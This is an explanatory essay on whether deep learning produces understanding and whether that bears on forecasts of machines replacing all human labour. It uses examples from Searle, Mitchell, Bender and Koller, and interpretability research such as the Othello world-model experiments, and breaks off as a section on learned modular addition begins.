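# How far AI is from human-like understanding, and when robots might make human labour obsolete

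## Why machine understanding and the end of human work are linked

People mostly ask whether machines understand anything, or could come to understand things as people do, separately from the question of when, if ever, machines will be able to do all human work. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises both questions, and they are linked because many people who doubt that machines will replace human labour doubt it because they think machines do not understand what they are doing.

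People have long expected machines to replace human workers entirely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicting in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The economist Daniel Susskind (2026) was still addressing the idea in April, in a lecture on how a world without work is possible at all, given that earlier alarms about automation proved mistaken. The question is pressing because the heads of large technology companies now hope to build, within a decade, an AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task. Roboticists tend to be more sceptical. An interviewer for the magazine Nautilus mentions a debate at which 80 per cent of an audience of some 3,000 people who work in robotics said that robots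 would not replace human workers soon.

### The machines in question

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how much each part of the input counts towards the result. To train a network to recognise cats, engineers give it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and use a procedure that adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the outputs fit. The engineers don't write the rules for recognising a cat themselves, and large networks have billions of weights. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, engineers can therefore know the arithmetic and the training goal perfectly well and still not know what procedure the finished network follows.

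A language model is a deep network that has learned from text, and now often from images and sound too. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts the list based on the tokens before it, so the list for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For most of its training, the network predicts the next token across enormous quantities of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer and, in newer "reasoning" models, write out intermediate steps before answering.

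Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so a model in use does not keep learning from its conversations. Anything it seems to remember is either in the text it is given or in a store that the product keeps outside the network.

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. Software treats part of the model's output as an action, such as a database query or a command to a computer, carries it out, and puts the result into the model's next input. Every step is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole can make decisions and react to their results. As Lin points out, engineers can therefore build very different systems around the same model.

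Agents can do only the work that passes through a computer, and the rest needs a body. Older industrial robots repeat paths that engineers programmed. In a robot controlled by a learned model, a network takes in camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in ordinary words, and repeatedly outputs the next small movement. Engineers train such networks on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, on practice in simulation, or on both. A robot foundation model is a network that has first learned from broad data, such as images, text and robot movements, and is then adapted to control robots.

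### What a forecast with a median means

Nobody knows in which year machines will become able to do all human work, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many years. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance that it will have happened by 2035, 50 per cent by 2060 and 75 per cent by 2150, leaving 25 per cent for later or never. The median of this forecast is 2060, the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent.

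This forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that it will happen before 2036, which is enough to plan for, and a 50 per cent chance that it won't have happened by 2060, so the median shouldn't be read as a prediction that it will happen in that year. Another forecaster with the same median might be nearly certain that the date falls between 2055 and 2065. Forecasters prefer medians to averages because nobody can compute an average date if some of the probability is on "never", whereas the median exists as long as the total probability eventually reaches 50 per cent. The best-known late date for the automation of all labour, 2116, is also a median, the year by which AI researchers who answered a survey in 2023, taken together, put the chance at 50 per cent.

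### The argument

The reasoning that ties the date to the question about understanding has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some work requires coping with situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Coping with such situations requires understanding them.
3. Deep learning does not produce understanding.
4. So machines built by deep learning cannot replace all human labour.

Anyone who accepts all of these premises should expect human labour to end only after someone invents a different method. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so they should give substantial probability to late dates or to never. Someone who rejects premise 2 can ignore understanding and track how many tasks machines complete, how well and at what cost. Someone who rejects premise 3 thinks that trained networks already understand, or will with more of the same training. On that view, the remaining obstacles to machines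 doing a given job are more ordinary: errors, limited memory, physical dexterity and cost.

The conclusion follows only if "understanding" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and the meaning can easily shift between them. Dealing with a surprise at work requires using information correctly in unfamiliar circumstances. People who deny that machines understand often mean something richer, such as having concepts like ours or some experience of the things words refer to. A machine might have the plainer ability without the richer one. Premises 2 and 3 would then both be true, each in its own sense of "understanding", but no conclusion about jobs would follow from them.

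The premise "deep learning has not produced understanding so far" supports a conclusion only about the present. Concluding that it never will requires a reason why it cannot. The conclusion that machines will never replace all human work is also weaker than it may sound, because it holds if even one kind of work is beyond them. It would still be true if machines did 95 per cent of what people are now paid for.

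### Gorbatenko's bartenders and waiter

Daniil Gorbatenko, a doctoral candidate in economics at Aix-Marseille University, gave an early and quite explicit version of the argument in Katoikos' *Will Robots Create a Permanent Underclass?*, an essay that first appeared on Medium. The essay is undated, but he cannot have written it before July 2016, because he refers to the results of a recent contest that Engadget's *This contest proved how far behind the times chatbots really are* (2016) covered on 14 July.

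Gorbatenko was answering Sam Bowman of the Adam Smith Institute, a British libertarian think tank. Bowman expected that someone might eventually invent a robot that was better, cheaper and quicker to learn than people at virtually any job. Well before that, he thought, robots would outdo a large part of the workforce at everything those workers could do, leaving them permanently unemployed.

Gorbatenko replied that computers follow coded instructions, and that following instructions is not understanding. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers messages in Chinese from a rule book without knowing the language. Gorbatenko asked what happens when the book has no rule for a character. Someone who knew Chinese could have the meaning explained in other characters, but the person relying on the rule book would be stuck. He inferred that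 robots might never cope with a situation their programmers had not taken into account.

His example came from a bar in Aix-en-Provence. A violent brawl broke out in the street, and some of the fighters tried to take refuge inside. The bartenders had to decide quickly, and they kept the group out. An ordinary description of bar work doesn't cover this, and a wrong decision could have got somebody badly hurt. The example supports premise 1 well, and most people who have worked with the public could give another. Gorbatenko admitted that one might call such moments inessential to most jobs, and that the point is difficult to prove either way.

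The rule book is the weaker part. It fits a program whose author listed the cases in advance, but a trained network contains no such list. The network will still produce an output for an input nobody anticipated, and that output may be sensible or absurd. We therefore need to ask how well deep learning responds to new situations, and we cannot determine this by thinking about missing rules.

In the second half of the essay, Gorbatenko turned to neural networks, where he had evidence. Researchers had shown that alterations too small for people to see could make a network misidentify a picture it had previously identified correctly. They had also generated images that were meaningless to people but that networks classified as guitars, bubbles or peacocks. He thought the fault was intrinsic to the method, and doubted that more sophisticated networks would reduce the errors to an acceptable rate.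 He illustrated the danger with a robot waiter that would never forget an order, but could cause irreparable harm if it misunderstood a customer who clearly asked for no nuts because of a severe allergy.

This argument differs from the one about the bar, although the Katoikos essay treats them as one. Nut allergies are not unforeseen, since restaurants deal with them every day. The worry is that a machine without understanding will occasionally make gross errors in routine cases that no person would make. If that is the problem, the argument no longer needs premise 1 and depends on error rates instead. Human waiters get allergies wrong too, so the relevant comparison is how often and how badly machines and waiters fail.

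His other piece of evidence was the contest, the Winograd Schema Challenge. It used sentences in which readers need common sense as well as grammar to tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen. According to MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity* (2016), the two best programs chose correctly 48 per cent of the time. Random choice would have scored 45 per cent, and the $25,000 prize required 90. Gorbatenko described the entrants as chatbots based on deep learning and took the result as another sign of an intrinsic flaw.

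It was poor evidence for that. Most entrants combined hand-coded grammar with a database of facts. One of the two joint leaders did use deep learning, and that team said it reached almost 60 per cent after fixing how its program read the questions. Google and Facebook did not enter. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reported that statistical models did well on Winograd sentences, apparently by exploiting subtle biases in how people had written them. By 2020, sceptics were arguing that machines lacked understanding despite passing the test, whereas in 2016 they had cited failure on it as their evidence.

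### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Unlike Gorbatenko, who wrote as an outsider to the field, Mitchell had worked in AI for decades when she argued for premise 3. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), which reprints her New York Times article of 5 November 2018, takes the phrase in its title from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether or when AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell uses the phrase for the gap between performing well on a task and grasping the situation the task belongs to.

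Mitchell based her argument on mistakes that AI programs make. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" in the sentence "the bareheaded man needed a hat". Google Translate, given a sentence about a pig in a pen, translated "pen" as the writing instrument. When researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs mislabelled other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle. A few inconspicuous stickers could make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. People would cope easily with such changes, and Mitchell concluded that the programs had learned shallow features of their training examples. She thought that people draw on common sense about objects and other people's motives, and form abstract concepts and analogies that they can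 adapt to new cases. She doubted that bigger networks and more data would give programs these abilities.

Systems from 2018 made these mistakes, and such lists soon go out of date, but researchers still draw the same kind of inference from newer mistakes. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman applied it to language models in 2023. In a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, could handle this version. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model often still answered as if the label had misled her. This suggests that the model had memorised a pattern instead of understanding belief. But in 2025 another team found that many such errors disappeared when the wording stated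 that one can see what is in a transparent bag. The model may therefore have represented beliefs well enough but lacked a fact about bags. A mistake shows that a model lacks something, but identifying what it lacks usually takes more experiments.

Mitchell herself was cautious about how much depended on understanding. In October 2018 she and two colleagues brought thirty researchers to the Santa Fe Institute, from fields as different as robotics and animal behaviour, to discuss the barrier. Mitchell reports that they shared the intuition that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding, and agreed that nobody had a good definition of it. She offered only a hypothesis that this lack "may underlie" the unreliability of AI. One of the questions the organisers circulated beforehand was how far a system needs to understand a situation to perform reliably outside its training, so the people best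 placed to assert premise 2 were treating it as open.

### The opposite view

People reject the conclusion on two separate grounds. Some are willing to assume that machines understand nothing, but think it makes no difference. As Bowman put it, "Human labour is an input and markets are about outputs". If a machine brings the right dish to the right table, with the nuts left out, more dependably than the staff did, the restaurant owner has no commercial reason to ask what it understood. On this view, coping with surprises is another kind of output, however it is produced, and premise 2 is true of people at most. Others hold that machines may already understand enough. Keller and Eisenmann object to inferring a simple mind from a simple training goal. They argue that predicting the next token is easy to state, but what a network has to develop to do it well may not be simple, and that models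 trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They do not claim that the models think as people do. Lin accepts that models can have substantial competence without a human-like mind, and would replace the general question with a narrower one about which concrete tasks a particular system can reliably perform.

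## What it means to understand something

Suppose a customer tells a waiter that she has a severe nut allergy and orders the chicken with green sauce. The sauce contains ground almonds, which the menu doesn't mention. A good waiter checks with the kitchen and suggests another dish. Most people would say that he understood her, but they could mean that he knew a certain fact, that he did the right thing, that he grasped why it was right, or that he could imagine how it feels to be unable to breathe. A machine might do some of these things without the others, so whether it could do a person's job depends on which of them the job requires.

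### Knowledge, performance and experience

Someone can know why a thing happened and still not understand it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, a paper in formal logic, uses the example of a child whose parents tell her that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows why the house burned, but she can't explain how wiring starts a fire. In symbols, t : φ means "t explains φ", and a person knows why φ is true if, for some t, she knows that t : φ. On Wei's approach, to understand why φ is true she also needs an explanation, s, of why t explains φ, or s : (t : φ). In the child's case, φ is the fire and t is the faulty wiring. She lacks s, which might be that a loose connection heats up and ignites whatever is next to it. Because explanations can go deeper, understanding comes in degrees, whereas philosophers typically treat knowledge as something a person either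 has or lacks.

A new waiter who has heard only "no green sauce for table six" is in the same position as the child. He will get this order right, but he may then bring the customer almond cake, because he doesn't know that the customer is allergic to nuts.

A program can also score higher on a test without understanding the subject better. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets 76 per cent of the answers right on a test where LOOK-UP gets 83. LOOK-UP still doesn't seem to understand falling objects better, because it contains only instances of the relationship between time and distance, whereas EQUATION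 contains the relationship itself. EQUATION, unlike LOOK-UP, can therefore answer questions about times that aren't in the table. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores would have to conclude that LOOK-UP understands better, so Chen and colleagues want people who cite a test score to say whether they are treating it as understanding itself or only as evidence of it.

Some people think that understanding requires experience as well. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. But nobody has a widely accepted way to measure experience, and even in people, feeling that they understand something is an unreliable sign that they do. Experience might also matter only because it produces understanding. Perhaps nobody can form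 an adequate idea of love without having felt it, but the feeling and the understanding would still be different things.

These distinctions support two working definitions. *Functional understanding* of a subject is the ability to use information about it correctly across varied and new tasks, whether or not the system experiences anything. *Human-like understanding* is functional understanding that also resembles ours in how the system acquired it, organises it and connects it to the world. Both come in degrees and apply to a particular subject, so a question about whether a machine understands can be settled only if it specifies the subject and how much understanding is required, as in "Does this machine understand nut allergies well enough to take orders?"

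### Three accounts of what produces it

The definition of functional understanding leaves open what makes the ability possible inside a mind or a machine. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) attribute human understanding to concepts, by which they mean mental models of things, situations, events and oneself that include cause and effect. This is a kind of world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change that a system can use to predict and plan. With a causal model, people can also work out what would have happened if things had been different, test a guess by intervening, and explain themselves to others. A waiter with a causal model of the allergy knows that a small amount of nut protein can set off a dangerous reaction, so he can work out that scraping the almonds off the top won't help, that a shared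 knife matters, and that a customer who merely dislikes nuts needs no such precautions.

Mitchell and Krakauer contrast this with BERT, an early language model, which came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. After they altered the questions to remove such clues, BERT did little better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote in early 2023 that the language models of the time lacked the abilities that causal models give people, except for "limited sparks". They left open whether larger systems of correlations might produce something functionally equivalent,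 or a new, non-human kind of understanding.

Philosophers who study knowledge often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. One way to make this more exact, which Wei discusses, is to treat understanding as compression. On this view, a person who understands a subject has a compact representation from which she can recover the facts she needs, rather than a long list of separate facts. For example, a restaurant could give its waiters a list of eighty dishes, each marked safe or unsafe for people with nut allergies. A waiter who understands the rule "no nuts in any form, not even traces" can rebuild that list from the recipes and also judge tonight's special. But compression can go too far. The rule "avoid anything crunchy" is even shorter, but it would miss dishes made with ground nuts, which could kill a customer.

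In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) applies a related account to neural networks. He proposes that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, because their internal terms don't match the structure of what they represent and they unify it only weakly. He calls this "fractured" understanding. A machine waiter of this kind might have separate habits for pesto, praline and almond flour, but no general rule connecting them. It would serve most customers safely, but its owner would find it hard to tell which foods the habits didn't cover.

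Other philosophers identify understanding with a cluster of abilities, such as explaining, predicting, spotting mistakes and handling altered cases. People who have one of these abilities usually have the others, so a teacher who hears a pupil explain something well assumes that the pupil can also do the exercise. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this assumption is risky for language models. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

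Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, some expert and some careless. Nobody presides and no juror grasps the whole case, yet the jury must deliver one verdict. Such a system is "polyphonic", or many-voiced. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output is produced by "sound circuitry", meaning parts of the network whose states and connections correspond to the facts and dependencies that matter to the task. The network must contain such circuitry, activate it in that case and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must prevail over less reliable mechanisms. It can be scattered around the network, and different circuitry may produce the output on different occasions.

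This lets Queloz and Beckmann separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably the circuitry controls what the model does. A machine waiter with deep understanding but a weak hold might explain cross-contamination perfectly in a quiz and still send out the almond sauce when the request comes in the middle of a long, noisy order. One with shallow understanding but a strong hold might know only a dozen dangerous dishes but never miss one. An owner who saw only a patchy record of orders could not tell which machine she had, although the first needs better control over what it already knows and the second needs to learn more. This distinction makes the polyphonic account more useful for questions about work than a verdict on whether the machine understands allergies.

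### The Chinese Room

All three accounts allow that a computer might understand something. Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program, however well it performed. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about restaurant stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could make similar inferences.

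Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. By following the rules, he matches the shapes that come in with shapes to send out. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in a story and questions about it, and he is sending back answers. He gets so good at this that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The argument runs as follows:

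1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then Searle would understand Chinese by running it.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer, simply as something that runs the program, has nothing that Searle lacks.
6. So no computer understands Chinese simply by running a program.

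Searle argues that a program handles symbols according to their form, or syntax, whereas thoughts have content, or semantics. In his view, syntax alone cannot produce semantics.

Searle's conclusion doesn't rule out thinking machines. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial device with the right causal powers might understand too. Thirty years after first making the argument, he restated its conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

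More importantly for jobs, Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Such a machine waiter would handle the almonds as well as any human waiter while understanding nothing. So even if the argument is sound, it gives a restaurant owner no reason to expect mistakes. Bishop (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* that AI systems make errors because computation cannot understand anything. The Chinese Room can't explain those errors, because the man in the room performs as well as people who do understand.

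The *systems reply* is that the man doesn't understand the story, but the whole system does, including him, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would then have two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

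Searle's answer to the systems reply, that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand, is less conclusive than he supposed. It depends on inferring that nothing in the man understands from the fact that the man doesn't, and an older case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reason to doubt that step. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. The person needn't know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves, but something in the arrangement produces the moves. Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question by insisting that the system must understand. But he assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding in his head, which a defender of the systems reply has no reason to grant.

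The *robot reply* is that the room doesn't understand because it lacks contact with the world. If engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected to hamburgers and the robot would understand. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Here too he looks for understanding in the man, although the reply attributes it to the robot. Searle admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind. He thought they should withdraw the credit once they learned it was running a formal program.

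### The missing character

Gorbatenko's point in the Katoikos essay about a character missing from the rule book was meant to rebut the systems reply but doesn't. If Searle's rules gave him no way to use an explanation of an unfamiliar character, people outside the room would soon notice, yet Searle stipulated that they can't tell his answers from a Chinese speaker's. Gorbatenko was describing a worse rule book, which only pairs listed symbols with listed responses.

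Such a list must fail on anything that isn't in it, as LOOK-UP does. EQUATION is also a rule that someone could follow without understanding any physics: multiply the number of seconds by itself and then by 4.9 to get the distance in metres. But it gives sensible answers even for times nobody listed, such as 3.71 seconds, because it captures the pattern behind the cases. A trained network may capture such patterns too.

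Language models can even pass the test Gorbatenko proposed, in which people explain an unknown symbol using other symbols. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them, and it generally produced sensible sentences.

A system that generalises can still be wrong, but unlike a list, it need not be limited to the cases its instructions cover. For example, EQUATION gives a bad answer for a feather because air resistance affects feathers far more than stones.

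### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower case than Searle's, asking what a system can learn from text alone. They define *form* as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and *meaning* as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation because it has access to only one side of it.

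"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus gives a passable reply by repeating the kind of praise the other islander gave earlier inventions. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

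Bender and Koller claim that their octopus doesn't know what the words mean and that it will be useless in an emergency. The second claim is a prediction about performance, and it is persuasive largely because the octopus has overheard so little. The two people it listens to may never have mentioned bears. The text used to train a modern language model includes survival guides, zoology and many accounts of people using sticks as weapons. A model can therefore give advice about situations it has never seen, whether or not it knows what the words mean.

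The claim about meaning is harder to settle. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. "Almond" gets some of its meaning from its relations to "nut", "marzipan" and "allergy", and text contains plenty of information about those relations. The reply works less well for sensations. In Mitchell and Krakauer's example, a person has to connect the word "tickle" to a feeling to know what a tickle is, and a language model can connect it only to other words.

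Another reply, which Chen and colleagues report, is that language models inherit connections to the things they mention from the people who wrote their training text. People today can refer to Napoleon, whom they never met, because a similar chain of speakers and writers connects them to him. Critics answer that a system needs senses or communicative intentions of its own.

Bender and Koller restricted their argument to training on form, and allowed that a system might learn meaning from richer data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also considers language alone insufficient. But many leading models are now trained on images and sound too, and robots have cameras, so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to them in its original form. Researchers disagreed even about text-only models. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51 per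 cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some nontrivial sense" and 49 per cent disagreed.

A text-only system's lack of connection to the world limits only some of the help it can give the allergic customer. It can warn her that frangipane contains almonds without ever having tasted one, but it can't see the crumbs on the chopping board.

### Whether work requires understanding

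The argument against full automation depends on the premise that a machine must understand unforeseen situations to cope with them. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), the economist Daniel Susskind and his father Richard use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match human experts only by copying how they think. In the standard counterexample, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does.

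The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about nature and machines, which he called "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he observed that termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one. He also gave the example of lifts, whose human operators used to follow rules about where to stop and how many people to carry. Engineers built such rules into control systems, which now run lifts without understanding what a floor is. Dennett thought that comprehension is real but comes in degrees, and that minds build it from competences, so a machine that keeps adding competences may be on its way to comprehension. Keller and Eisenmann likewise object to treating cognition as all or nothing, and point out that cognitive abilities also vary between people.

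Deep Blue and the lift show that machines can do some skilled or paid work without human-like understanding. They are weaker evidence that machines can handle surprises, because the rules of chess don't change during a game and a building keeps the same floors. If a passenger has a heart attack between the third and fourth floors, a human operator can respond, but the old control circuit can't. Coping with such an event requires functional understanding, almost by definition, but the claim that it requires human-like understanding is unsupported. Anyone who argues that jobs will survive because machines lack understanding therefore has to show that deep learning cannot produce functional understanding.

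Chen and colleagues suggest that experience and personal history may matter more when a machine serves as a therapist or companion. They cite research in which AI-generated empathy lost its value once people recognised it as artificial. In such work, customers are partly paying for human-like understanding, or at least for the belief that they are receiving it.

A restaurant owner can see whether a machine brings the right plates to the right tables, how often it makes mistakes, how serious they are and what it all costs. Whether it experiences anything is hidden from her. Even if she cares only about outputs, as Bowman would expect, she has to decide now whether to trust outputs the machine hasn't produced yet.

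A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect. If the machine's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, its chance of taking n allergy orders without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 faultless orders let the owner rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about one in a thousand. This limit applies to future orders only if they are like past ones.

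Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the same difficulty with a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. Knowing that the model scored 95 per cent on a diagnostic test isn't enough for her to decide whether to trust it this time. She would like to know its record on similar cases, but she can't tell which cases are similar without knowing what disease the patient has, which is what she is asking the model. They conclude that she needs to know what the model's answer is based on, and that this amounts to asking what it has understood, even if she doesn't use that word.

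Employers face the same uncertainty about human staff, but a waiter who can explain cross-contamination will usually act on it. GPT-4o's failed rhyme shows why it is risky to assume the same of a machine. The restaurant owner can learn more by varying the cases. She can reword the request, bury it in a long order, put an almond dish on the menu under an invented name, or have a customer say that she loves nuts but that her son, who is sharing the meal, can't go near them. If the machine responds correctly to all of these, it is probably tracking the allergy and not just the word "nut". Checking this more directly would require looking inside the network.

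## What trained networks represent inside

Engineers can read every number in a neural network as it runs, and they can change any of those numbers and run it again. Interpreting the numbers is harder. Each layer of a language model turns a token into thousands of unlabelled numbers, called activations. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the activations stand for and what calculation they belong to.

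In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the findings into three levels. At the first, a network has something like a concept, because it responds the same way to many descriptions of one thing. At the second, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change. At the third, it has replaced a store of separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

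### Concepts as directions

We can treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in this space, so the further the point lies in the "nut" direction, the more strongly the network is representing nuts. To test for such a direction, researchers train a *linear probe*. They collect activations from texts that mention nuts and texts that don't, then look for a list of weights w and a number b such that w · x + b is positive for activations x from the first kind of text and negative for those from the second. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text mentions nuts, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

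A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. To discover other directions, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was shown or mentioned.

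That could still have been a by-product with no effect on the model's answers. To test this, the researchers fixed the activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally replied that it had none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz warn, however, that some directions found this way are statistical artefacts.

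Networks also store connections between directions. When the bridge direction is active, weights in a later part of the same layer can add the "San Francisco" direction, which lets the model complete a sentence about where the bridge is. These connections are fixed once training ends, so they can't record facts that keep changing, such as which tables a waiter has served.

### The Othello experiments

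Researchers have studied this second ability most closely with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Knowing who played on a square therefore doesn't tell you whose disc is there now.

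*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello played with random legal moves. The model received only the moves, as 60 arbitrary symbols, and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or shown a board. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

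The researchers then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more flexible, non-linear probe got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. A flexible probe might compute the board rather than read it from the activations, but the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from training.

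Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

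Both teams also changed the network's internal board to test whether its predictions would change to match. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the push and 0.1 with it. In Li's version, this worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

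From about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full internal board appears. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler cues are enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing the internal board still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method at once. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to larger language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these models arrived at very similar internal boards.

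### From memorised sums to a method

The clearest example of the third level is a network that learned to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

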